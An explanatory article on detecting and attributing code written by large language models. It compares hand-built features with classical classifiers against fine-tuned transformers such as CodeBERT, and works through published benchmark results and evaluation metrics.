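# Detecting code written by large language models: fine-tuned transformers compared with classical machine learning

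## What a code detector decides and how it is scored

A code detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of source code was written by a human or by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Researchers call the model that wrote a file its generator. Most detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples to sort inputs into fixed classes, and two kinds dominate the research. Classical classifiers use features that a person chose in advance, such as the share of comment lines or the average length of a variable name. Fine-tuned transformers are neural networks that have already learned from large amounts of text or code and are then trained further on labelled files to classify code.

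Several groups want to know whether a model wrote a piece of code. *Is This You, LLM?*, by Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli, notes that schools and universities may count LLM use as cheating, depending on what an assignment is for. Security-sensitive organisations may forbid models hosted by third parties, since a prompt can leak internal code, and their auditors then need a way to check compliance. Licensing is also a concern, because code models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word. *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, the Association for Computational Linguistics' call for entries to a 2026 detection competition, lists hiring evaluations alongside academic integrity and software security. *Attributing ChatGPT-generated Source Codes*, by Choi and Mohaisen, adds malware analysis, where knowing that a model wrote the code is a first step towards a defence.

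### Detection, attribution and the four-way question

Detection means deciding whether a person or a generator wrote a file, while attribution means identifying the generator or its family. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) argue that naming the individual model becomes less practical as models multiply. Their benchmark, *AICD Bench*, has about two million code samples from 77 generators and tests attribution only by family (OpenAI's models, the Llama models, the Qwen models and so on), with "human" as a twelfth possible answer.

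Much real code is neither purely human nor purely machine-written, so Orel and colleagues also test classification into four classes. These are human code, machine code, hybrid code (written by a person, then rewritten or completed by an LLM) and adversarial code (produced by a model that was prompted or further trained to make its output look human). The boundary between hybrid and machine code is unclear. The best classifier in their tests labelled 58% of hybrid files as fully machine-written and recognised only 39% as hybrid. Most of those errors came from a collection of human programs that an LLM had rewritten, for which "machine-written" is a defensible label. Anyone building a two-class detector must choose which class hybrid code belongs to. When Orel and colleagues reduced the four classes to two for one of their detectors, they counted everything except pure human code as machine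 code. That rule would not suit a university that allows students to tidy their work with an LLM.

The two most detailed comparisons of transformers with classical methods contain no human code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-AuthorBench, a dataset of C programs written by eight LLMs. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-NodeJS, a dataset of JavaScript programs written by twenty. Both therefore test attribution, not detection. A classifier trained on either dataset has no "human" label, so it will attribute even a student's own homework to one of the models. A high score is evidence that models differ from one another in style, but whether people differ from models has to be tested on separate data. Random guessing scores 50% on a balanced two-class test and 5%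 on a balanced twenty-class one, so a score of 88% is far more impressive with twenty models than with two.

Attribution is the older problem, and researchers first worked on it with human authors. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on features of layout, word choice and syntax. With 300 trees and nine files per person, it picked the right author out of 1,600 programming-contest entrants about 93% of the time. Choi and Mohaisen later applied that method unchanged to ChatGPT's code, and its accuracy was only 8.3% to 29.2%, but a version they trained on just two classes, ChatGPT and human, reached 87%. *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2023) introduced GPTSniffer, a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on Java from ChatGPT and from people.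 CodeBERT is a transformer pretrained on code and its documentation. The 2015 work predates code-writing LLMs, and GPTSniffer learned from fewer than 1,500 snippets and a single early chatbot, so their scores are no guide to how a detector would do on current models.

### Learning from labelled files

Both kinds of classifier learn by supervised classification, without hand-written rules about what machine code looks like. Researchers collect files whose origin they know, label each one ("human", "machine" or the name of a generator), and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible.

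Researchers can generate the machine-written half of a dataset themselves, but for the human half they need code that no model has touched. Gurioli and colleagues took theirs from Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same programming tasks in many languages. They used a version dated 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, whereas code scraped from a public repository in 2026 can't be assumed to be human-written. An open model, StarCoder2, then translated the solutions from one language into another to produce machine-written counterparts. This gave 121,247 snippets in ten languages, with a human answer and a machine answer to each task.

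Researchers then divide the labelled files into three parts. The classifier learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make choices that training does not make automatically, such as how many trees to grow or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to get the score they publish. If they keep adjusting the detector to improve its test score, the test set becomes a second validation set and the score will be too high. Nguyen and colleagues split their data 80:10:10. The SemEval competition's task of telling human from machine code uses much more data, with 500,000 files for training (238,000 human and 262,000 machine), 100,000 for validation and 500,000 for testing, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026).

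A transformer reads a file as a sequence of tokens, which are short units such as a keyword, a name or a bracket. The Java statement `int x = 5;` becomes five tokens, and an eight-line example program from Nguyen and colleagues comes to about 45. Many of the transformers in this research accept at most 512 tokens. At the density of the example program, that is about 90 lines, but fewer in practice because real tokenisers split long names into several tokens. Any code beyond the limit is discarded, which researchers call truncation.

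A detector with an input limit can use only part of a long file, so its designers must choose which part to keep. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, joined the first 256 tokens of each file to the last 256. When they cut the input from 512 tokens to 64, their validation score fell from 99.3 to 94.6. A classical classifier usually has no such limit, because features such as comment counts and indentation can be measured over the entire file.

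### Scoring 1,000 files

Suppose a detector goes through a test set of 1,000 files, of which people wrote 700 and a generator wrote 300. (The numbers are invented.) A confusion matrix sets the true origin of the files against the detector's output:

| True origin | Output: machine | Output: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Human | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |
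| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts:

| Score | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all files the detector got right | (240 + 630) / 1,000 | 0.870 |
| Precision | share of flagged files that really are machine-written | 240 / 310 | 0.774 |
| Recall | share of machine-written files that the detector flagged | 240 / 300 | 0.800 |
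| False positive rate | share of human-written files that the detector flagged | 70 / 700 | 0.100 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.774 × 0.800 / (0.774 + 0.800) | 0.787 |

The F1 in the table is for the "machine" class. For the "human" class, precision is 630/690, recall is 630/700 and F1 is 0.906. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, (0.787 + 0.906) / 2 = 0.847, so each class counts equally however many files it has. With more than two classes, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes.

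Macro-F1 is useful when the classes are uneven. A detector that labels every file human would have an accuracy of 0.70 on these 1,000 files but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for the machine class is zero.

Chauhan and Nur fine-tuned CodeBERT on a SemEval task with eleven classes, human code plus ten LLM families, in which 88.4% of the files were human. The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.884 and a macro-F1 of 0.086. Labeling every file "human" would give an F1 of 0.938 for the human class and zero for the other ten, which averages to a macro-F1 of 0.085, so the model had learned almost nothing about telling the classes apart. When they trained again with extra weight on the rare classes, accuracy dropped to 0.787 but macro-F1 rose to 0.345. Choosing between the two models by accuracy would therefore favor the first, which hardly ever identifies a generator.

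Random guessing does not always give a macro-F1 of 0.5. On the human-or-machine test of *AICD Bench*, where the classes are uneven, a random guesser gets 0.457 and a detector that always names the more common class gets 0.438. A macro-F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a trivial detector on the same files.

The false positive rate measures how often a detector would wrongly accuse a student of submitting machine-written code. Accuracy and macro-F1 don't measure this, and papers often leave readers to calculate it as one minus the recall of the human class. Chauhan and Nur's two-class detector has a macro-F1 of 0.845 on the SemEval test set, but it flags 24% of human-written files and misses about 6% of machine-written ones (recall is 0.760 for human code and 0.938 for machine code). It is clearly biased towards labelling code as machine-written, although they describe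 its performance as balanced, "indicating no systematic bias toward either class". In their ethics statement, they cite the 0.760 recall and call human review essential before any consequential decision.

Chauhan and Nur's precision and recall figures are consistent with a test set of roughly equal numbers of human and machine files. On such a set they imply an accuracy of about 0.85, but the reported accuracy is 0.892. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different sets of files.

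Precision depends on the mix of files as well as on the detector. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the share of flagged files that are human-written rises as the share of machine-written files falls.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

A test set is in-distribution when its files have the same programming languages, kinds of task and generators as the training files. It is out-of-distribution when something about the files is new to the classifier. Researchers usually distinguish new languages, new generators and new domains, where a domain is the purpose the code serves. Code style can vary by domain, since contest solutions tend to be terse while research code often has long explanatory comments. Orel and colleagues split their human-or-machine test into four parts, one for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar language and familiar or unfamiliar domain.

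The SemEval data show how much the code a detector is used on can differ from the code it was trained on. The training files are all short algorithmic programs, 91% in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test set adds Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as research and production code. The validation set resembles the training set, so a validation score measures only in-distribution performance, even if the researchers kept the two sets strictly separate. Chauhan and Nur's detector scored 0.993 on validation and 0.845 on test.

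*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for a fine-tuned CodeBERT, from an F1 of 0.9935 on the training data to 0.3532 on unseen languages and domains. Recall on the unseen data was still 0.8789, but precision was 0.2210 because the detector labelled nearly everything as machine-written. About 78 of every hundred files it flagged were human-written. The 0.3532 is the F1 of the machine class alone, which can be checked from the precision and recall, so it is not directly comparable with Chauhan and Nur's 0.845, which is a macro-F1.

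GPTSniffer showed the same pattern in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on human and ChatGPT answers to the same textbook exercises, then tested it on 240 snippets from unrelated sources. It caught all 120 ChatGPT snippets but also flagged 90 of the 120 human ones. Accuracy was 0.62, and the F1 score was 0.73 for the ChatGPT class, 0.40 for the human class and 0.56 as a macro average. When they shuffled all the sources together before splitting, accuracy rose to between 0.90 and 0.96, and on the paired exercises alone it was 0.99 or 1.00.

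In-distribution scores are useful to an instructor who sets the same exercises every year. The instructor has old student answers, can ask a model for as many machine answers as needed, and will judge more answers to those same exercises. Nguyen and colleagues recommend their paired setup for this situation, and the high score is the relevant one there, at least until students switch to a model that the detector was not trained on.

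## Building a detector from measured features: tree ensembles, SVMs and nearest neighbours

To build a classical detector, a researcher chooses which features to measure, measures them in every labelled file, trains a classifier on the measurements, and tunes the classifier's settings on validation data. The classifier receives only a list of numbers for each file, called the feature vector, so a stylistic habit that no feature measures can't affect the result.

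### Choosing what to measure

Layout features cover indentation, blank lines and line length. Average leading spaces, average leading tabs and the share of blank lines ranked highest when Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, trained a random forest on a benchmark of 600,000 files, mostly Python. Layout is also the easiest thing to change, since an automatic formatter can rewrite a file's spacing in a second. *Whodunit* (2024) measured how much that matters. It used XGBoost, a tree ensemble, with 140 style features to separate 798 human from 798 GPT-4 solutions to Python problems on the contest site CodeChef. The AUC was 0.91, and it fell only to 0.89 without the features that a cheat could easily alter, such as blank lines and whitespace. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so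 guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

Bisztray and colleagues found that keeping or removing comments changed the accuracy of most of their classical classifiers by two to three percentage points in telling GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's. No structural metric changed it by more than about 0.4 points. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a pipeline that started with about 30 features and ended with two: the share of lines that are comments, and the share of words in the comments that are verbs. The verb share is meant to detect comments that narrate what the code does.

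Names can be measured by their average length, by the ratio of `snake_case` to `camelCase`, or by how often a name contains a verb.

Token n-grams are runs of one, two or three consecutive tokens. Counting them needs no theory of style, because the training data determine which ones matter. The usual weight is TF-IDF, which multiplies a token's frequency in a file by a factor that shrinks as more files contain it:

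TF-IDF(t, d) = (count of t in d ÷ number of tokens in d) × ln(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of training files and n is the number that contain t. Orel and colleagues split each file at whitespace, kept 5,000 n-grams, and used truncated singular value decomposition to replace those columns with 500 weighted mixtures of them. Splitting at whitespace discards it, so these features contain no information about indentation or blank lines, the cues that ranked highest for Nirob and colleagues.

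An abstract syntax tree (AST) represents a program's structure, with a node for each loop, condition, assignment and so on. A detector can use the frequency of each node type and of each parent-child pair, or bigram, such as an `if` directly inside a `for`. Renaming variables or reformatting the file doesn't change these frequencies. However, the list of features gets long, and many of its entries are zero. Orel and colleagues used every AST attribute that occurred in their training data, which gave 543 features for three languages and 1,030 for nine. Only 75% of the 1,030 were ever non-zero. They attribute the weak results of AST features on their four-way task to this sparsity.

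Software engineers had measures of complexity long before anyone needed to detect LLMs. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points in a function plus one. Halstead volume treats a program as a string of operators (`+`, `if`, `return`) and operands (names and constants), and estimates its information content:

V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct ones.

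### One short program as a vector

This Python function is enough to show how the measurements work:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    # add up the even numbers
    total = 0

    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Six of its eight lines are code, one is a comment and one is blank. For TF-IDF, suppose the training set has 10,000 files and 1,000 of them contain the token `total`.

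| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blank lines | 1 / 8 | 0.125 |
| Average indentation of non-blank lines | 36 spaces / 7 | 5.14 |
| Share of comment lines | 1 / 8 | 0.125 |
| Share of verbs in comment words | 1 / 5 | 0.20 |
| Average length of distinct names | (8 + 4 + 5 + 1) / 4 | 4.5 |
| TF-IDF of `total` | 3/26 × ln(10,000 / 1,000) | 0.27 |
| Frequency of "`if` inside `for`" | 1 pair / 6 statement nodes | 0.17 |
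| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 decisions + 1 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | (9 + 12) × log₂(9 + 6) | 82.0 |

The right-hand column is the feature vector. The token `=` also occurs in the function, but if 9,900 of the 10,000 files contain it, its TF-IDF weight is only 0.0004, so it contributes little to the vector.

Several of these values depend on conventions. The Halstead count above treats keywords as operators and ignores brackets and colons, which another tool might count. If the condition were `n % 2 == 0 and n > 0`, a tool that counts only branches and loops would still give a complexity of 3, but the SemEval pipeline also counts logical operators and would give 4. Two studies that both list "cyclomatic complexity" may therefore compute different values for the same code, and anyone reusing a trained detector needs the tool that computed its features as well as the classifier.

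Extracting comments and syntax trees also requires a parser for the file's programming language. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* first trained a small classifier to identify the language from short character sequences. It was right on about 95% of 1,000 test files. Most of its mistakes confused C with C++ or C# with Java, and the grammars in each pair are similar enough that these mistakes changed the features little.

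The last step before training is often to put the features on one scale. In the example, Halstead volume is 82 and the comment share is 0.125, so any method that adds up differences across features would respond almost entirely to Halstead volume. The standard fix is to subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set alone. SVMs, nearest-neighbour methods and most linear models need this, but trees don't.

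### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether the comment share is above 0.2, and gives each file the majority label of the training files that reached the same leaf. Training chooses the test that splits the files into the purest two groups. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. Five human and five machine files together have an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a test sends four machine files and one human file to one side and the reverse to the other, each side has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the split lowers impurity by 0.18. Training repeats the search on each side until the tree reaches a maximum depth or the groups are too small to split.

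A decision tree's main settings are its maximum depth and minimum leaf size. A shallow tree trains quickly, and a person can read it. The SemEval system used one two questions deep. A deep tree tends to memorise its training files, and small changes to the data can produce a very different tree.

A random forest reduces that instability by averaging. It trains hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the files, and allows only a random subset of features at each split so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest labels a file by a vote or by averaging the trees' probabilities. The main settings are the number of trees and the number of features considered per split. More trees take more time but rarely hurt accuracy, and the trees can be trained in parallel. Forests suit code features because those features are numerous, correlated and measured on very different scales. Forests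 do less well on thousands of mostly empty TF-IDF columns, since a random subset of the columns may contain nothing useful for the split.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η × h_m(x)

F is the running score, h_m is the new tree, and η is the learning rate, often around 0.1. For detection, the probability that a file is machine-written is 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). If the model currently gives a machine-written file a probability of 0.3, the error is 0.7, and training fits the next tree to the errors for all the training files.

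XGBoost and CatBoost are two widely used versions of gradient boosting. XGBoost sets the output of each leaf to (sum of errors) / (H + λ), where H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the files in the leaf and λ is a penalty that keeps small leaves from having large effects. For four machine-written files at p = 0.5, the errors add up to 2 and H is 1, so the output is 2 without the penalty and 1 with λ = 1. In ordinary boosting, a file's own label influences the model used to compute its error, which makes the errors look too small. To address this, CatBoost puts the files in a random order and computes each error with a model trained only on earlier files.

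Boosting needs more tuning than a random forest because the number of trees, their depth, the learning rate and the penalties all interact. It's often the strongest method on tables of mixed features because it can combine many weak cues, including cues that matter only together. It can also closely fit chance patterns in the training set.

### SVMs and nearest neighbours

A linear SVM computes a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, and assigns the class by its sign. Training chooses the weights that minimise

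½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for machine-written files and −1 for human ones. The first term favours a wide margin between the classes, and the second penalises files that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The main setting, C, determines how much those violations count. Training is very fast, and the method copes well with thousands of TF-IDF columns. Its weakness is that each feature can push in only one direction. If human files have either very few comments or very many and machine files are in between, no single weight on the comment share can express that. Logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability, has the same limitation.

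An SVM with an RBF kernel replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to training files, K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), so its boundary can curve. γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it's too large, each training file influences only its immediate surroundings and the classifier overfits. Training compares files in pairs, so the computation grows steeply with the amount of data. A training set of 500,000 files has 250 billion ordered pairs, so a kernel SVM at that size usually needs a sample or an approximation.

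The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) needs no training beyond storing the vectors. To classify a file, it finds the k closest training files, often five, and takes a majority vote. Most of the computation happens at prediction time, when kNN compares each new file with the stored ones. Its settings are k and the distance measure.

Uninformative features are a particular problem for kNN. Suppose a detector has 300 independent features, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and only five differ between human and machine code, by one standard deviation each. Two files of the same class then have an expected squared distance of 600, and two files of different classes have 605. The squared distance between individual pairs has a standard deviation of about 49, which is far larger than the difference of 5. With only the five useful features, the expected squared distances would be 10 and 15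 with a standard deviation of about 6, and a file's nearest neighbours would be informative about its class. Trees are less affected because each split uses one feature and training can pass over the useless ones.

Bisztray and colleagues tested all of these methods on C programs by five generators, with 3,200 training programs for each. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Method | Main setting | Accuracy | Training time |
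|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 400 trees, depth 9 | 90.8% | 57 s |
| Random forest | 400 trees | 88.0% | 38 s |
| SVM, RBF kernel | not listed beyond the kernel | 81.4% | 40 s |
| Bagged trees | 10 trees | 78.4% | 19 s |
| SVM, linear | at most 2,000 iterations | 74.6% | 1 s |
| kNN | 5 neighbours | 71.4% | under 1 s |
| Single decision tree | depth at most 8 | 58.9% | 1 s |

Bagged trees are a forest without the random choice of features. As the mechanisms would suggest, combinations of many trees scored well above a single tree and kNN, although the best fine-tuned transformer scored 4.6 points higher than XGBoost. The gaps partly reflect the settings. A depth limit of 8 is restrictive for a single tree that has to separate five classes, and the bagged ensemble had only ten trees, compared with the forest's 400.

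### Picking the settings

When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, researchers compare settings by cross-validation. They divide the training files into, say, ten parts, train on nine, score on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been scored once.

Most classifiers output a score, so the threshold for calling a file machine-written is another setting to choose. Nirob and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data. A university worried about false accusations should choose a higher one. A tuned threshold may not work as well on new data. The SemEval team sorted files into three groups by length and tuned a separate threshold for each, which worked very well on validation data but not consistently on the test set.

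### A separate detector for each generator

The most detailed study of measured features is *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* by Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024, latest version November 2026). They sampled 20,000 Python functions and 20,000 classes (bundles of related functions and data) from open-source projects. They gave each one's docstring, the description a programmer writes at the top, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-OSS and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked each model for the code. They kept only the tasks that all four models completed, so that no model's score could benefit from easier tasks. That left 14,485 functions and 11,913 classes, each with one human version and four machine versions.

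Rahman and colleagues used Understand, a commercial code-analysis tool, to compute 18 metrics for functions and 39 for classes. The metrics cover line counts, comments, complexity and, for classes, links to other classes. Many nearly duplicate one another, so the researchers removed the redundant ones and kept six for functions and between nine and twelve for classes.

They then compared eight classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes, kNN, an SVM, a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost and a small neural network. They trained a separate human-or-machine detector for every combination of generator and level, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation 30 times for each. CatBoost was in the top-ranked group in all eight combinations, so they used it for the final tests. The table gives its AUC and the differences in style between each generator's functions and the human ones.

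| Generator | AUC, functions | AUC, classes | Length (δ) | Comment-to-code ratio (δ) | Cyclomatic complexity (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.961 | 0.887 | −0.69 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.795 | 0.808 | +0.41 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.714 | 0.806 | +0.21 | −0.19 | +0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.681 | 0.830 | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

The δ columns give Cliff's delta, which compares every machine-written function with every human-written one. It is the share of pairs in which the machine-written function has the higher value minus the share in which it has the lower value. By convention, an absolute value below 0.147 is negligible and one above 0.474 is large.

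GPT-3.5 is much easier to detect than the other three. Its functions averaged 1.22 comment lines against 9.57 for people, a δ of −0.81. A single feature's AUC is (1 + |δ|) / 2, so counting comment lines would correctly rank about 91% of pairs made up of one human and one GPT-3.5 function. Early research mostly reported results for GPT-3.5, and Rahman and colleagues argue that this made detection look closer to solved than it is. For Claude 3 Haiku's functions, the detector's precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.64. The test set has equal numbers of human and machine functions, so the detector must have flagged about 38% of the human ones, which is far too many for almost any use.

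The signs of the differences in the table matter more than their sizes. Only two of the 18 function metrics, total lines and executable lines, differed from the human versions by a non-negligible amount for all four generators. Both were lower for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku but higher for GPT-OSS and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a rule that flags short functions would flag GPT-3.5's functions and miss GPT-OSS's. No class metric differed by a non-negligible amount for all four.

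The comment-to-code ratio was the only metric selected in all eight combinations. Among functions, only GPT-OSS had a higher ratio than the human code. Among classes, GPT-OSS was clearly higher and the other three models were almost level with people. These measurements contradict one passage in the paper, which takes the metric's consistent selection to mean that all four models comment more than people do. A detector therefore has to learn separately for each generator whether a higher ratio points to model-written or human code.

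The choice of human code probably also matters here. Each task started from a docstring, and the comment metrics count documentation as comments, so the human functions in this dataset are documented. Many student programs are undocumented, so a detector that has learned to associate few comments with GPT-3.5 could easily flag an ordinary homework file.

An experiment on evasion supports this suspicion. Rahman and colleagues simulated deleting all comments from the machine-written test code by setting its comment metrics to zero, and left the human code unchanged. The AUC of the detector for GPT-OSS classes, which had learned to associate many comments with machine code, fell from 0.808 to 0.490, no better than guessing. The AUC of the detector for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions rose from 0.714 to 0.994. An AUC that high is possible only if nearly all of the human functions had comments, so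 that having none identified code as machine-written. Deleting comments would be unlikely to make detection easier if the human code had none either.

The detectors also did much worse on newer code. On 846 functions and 555 classes from GitHub repositories created after the end of 2024, AUC fell by an average of 26 percentage points. It was 0.372 for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions and 0.432 for Claude 3 Haiku's classes. An AUC of 0.372 means that, given one human function and one LLM function, the detector usually ranked the human one as more machine-like. This is worse than random guessing, to which Rahman and colleagues compare these results. They suggest that the models' style may have changed over time, that the models may have seen the older code in training, or that the new code may differ in length and complexity. Some of the "human" code in repositories from 2025 onwards may also have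 been written by an LLM. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-generated writing, had a higher AUC than the CatBoost detectors in four of the eight combinations. At its standard threshold, though, it found only 15% to 64% of the machine-written code, while the CatBoost detectors found 61% to 87%. The comparison favours CatBoost in one respect, because each of its detectors was trained on code from the same generator it was tested on.

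In practice, nobody knows in advance which model a student used. Rahman and colleagues propose running all four detectors and taking a majority vote, but they didn't test this. If the models' coding styles differ as much as their data suggest, only the GPT-OSS detector might flag code from GPT-OSS, and the majority vote would miss it. Flagging a file whenever any detector flags it would catch more machine-written code, but it would also combine the false alarms of all four.

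### Feeding a pretrained encoder's vectors to a classical classifier

Instead of measuring features by hand or fine-tuning a transformer, a researcher can train a classical classifier on the output of an encoder such as CodeBERT, which turns each token of a file into a vector of 768 numbers. The researcher leaves the encoder's weights unchanged ("frozen") and combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole file, which the classifier takes as input.

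Nirob and colleagues combined them by averaging:

e = Σ mₜHₜ ÷ Σ mₜ

Hₜ is the vector of token t, and mₜ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for the padding that brings short files up to a fixed length. Each result was then scaled to length 1. The encoder needs to process each file only once, and the vectors can then be reused for any number of classifiers. CodeBERT's 512-token limit still applies.

They trained the same kinds of classifier on these vectors and on their hand-made features, and the best method depended on the input. On the hand-made features, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.995, against 0.953 for logistic regression. On the CodeBERT vectors, logistic regression was slightly better, with 0.993 against 0.990 for the forest. This is probably because an encoder spreads information over many coordinates, which a weighted sum can combine in one step, while a tree splits on one coordinate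 at a time. The hand-made features are a few meaningful columns whose effects depend on thresholds and combinations, so they probably suit a forest better.

On 100,000 test files, the forest with hand-made features had an F1 of 0.971, compared with 0.965 for logistic regression on the vectors. The forest had slightly lower precision (0.961 against 0.969) but higher recall. These differences are small, so a few dozen easily computed features did about as well as a large pretrained network.

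Nirob and colleagues also conclude that the encoder's vectors hold up better when the data change. Their scores give little support for this, since the forest's F1 was 0.971 on both validation and test data, which shows no sign of such a change. The SemEval team ran a harder test on a 1,000-file sample of the competition's test data, which included unseen languages. Using the best classical classifier for each encoder, the team found that macro-F1 fell from 98.21 on validation to 25.11 on test with vectors from GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also learns how data move through a program. With vectors from CodeT5+, another pretrained code model, it fell from 97.46 to 49.39. The team attributes most of the drop to training data that were mostly Python, and suggests that the classifiers learned cues such as indentation that are less informative in C# or JavaScript. Adding the encoders'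 vectors to the hand-made features also brought no improvement, and the trained classifiers gave the vectors almost no weight.

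## Fine-tuning a transformer as a detector

Nirob and colleagues froze CodeBERT's weights and trained only the classifier on top of it. Fine-tuning trains both together, so the encoder changes until its vectors separate the classes. Nobody has to choose features or find a parser for each language, but training takes far more computation, and it's much harder to find out which cues the finished detector relies on.

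### From a file to a probability

A tokeniser first splits the file into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a marker at each end, so a model with a 512-token limit has room for 510 tokens of code.

Files longer than the model's input limit have to be shortened or split. For attribution, Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, kept the beginning and end of each file with a delimiter in between. During training they randomly took 50%, 60% or 70% of the kept text from the beginning, so the model got slightly different cuts of the same file. For detection they split long files into up to six overlapping chunks and scored each one. The final score gave equal weight to the average of the chunk scores without the highest and lowest and the average of the two highest.

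Suppose six chunks get machine probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95. The plain average is 0.49, but this rule gives 0.61. The rule biases the result towards "machine", especially for long human-written files, which have more chunks that might score high by mistake. Tuning the decision threshold, as Ispas and Nisioi did, can correct this bias on average, but not equally for short and long files.

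The encoder then turns each token into a vector. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the vectors in the file. This is self-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the token vectors multiplied by three different learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors in K. The product QKᵀ has a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A file with 512 tokens has 262,144 pairs, and one with 2,048 tokens has 16 times as many, which is why so many encoders accept at most 512 tokens.

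After the last layer, the detector keeps only h, the vector of the start marker. The marker has no content of its own, but every layer mixes information from the rest of the file into its vector, and fine-tuning adjusts the encoder so that h contains what the classifier needs.

A small classification head turns h into one number, called a logit, for each class. Many detectors use a single linear layer. In CodeT5-Authorship, the detector that Bisztray and colleagues built, the head has two:

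z = W₂ · dropout(GELU(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and W₁ reduces the vector's dimension. GELU(x) is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the two linear layers would be equivalent to one. Dropout sets a random 20% of the values to zero during training, so that the head can't depend on a few of them. Gurioli and colleagues had already put almost the same head on the same encoder in 2024, with ReLU (which replaces every negative number with zero) instead of GELU.

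Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2.0 for "machine" and 0.5 for "human" give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

### Adjusting the weights

Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over the training files, where p is the detector's probability for the correct class. The file above would have a loss of 0.20 if a model wrote it and 1.70 if a person did. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the true value (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). Gradient boosting fits its next tree to this same difference. In fine-tuning, backpropagation carries it back through the head and every layer of the encoder, and an optimiser changes each weight slightly.

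Published settings are fairly similar. Two detectors in the table come up again below. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) presented CodeGPTSensor in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) presented DroidDetect in *Droid*, and its data include over a million code samples from 43 generators.

| Detector | Base model | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size |
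|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Nur, detection | UniXcoder | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 16 |
| Chauhan and Nur, attribution | CodeBERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 32 |
| CodeGPTSensor | UniXcoder | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | up to 20 | 8 |
| DroidDetect | ModernBERT base / large | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 64 / 40 |

An epoch is one pass through the training files, and the batch size is the number of files used for each update of the weights. The learning rate sets the size of the updates. It's tiny because large updates would destroy the useful information in the pretrained weights. Many teams raise it gradually at the start of training, although Chauhan and Nur lost only 0.2 points of validation macro-F1 when they left out this warm-up.

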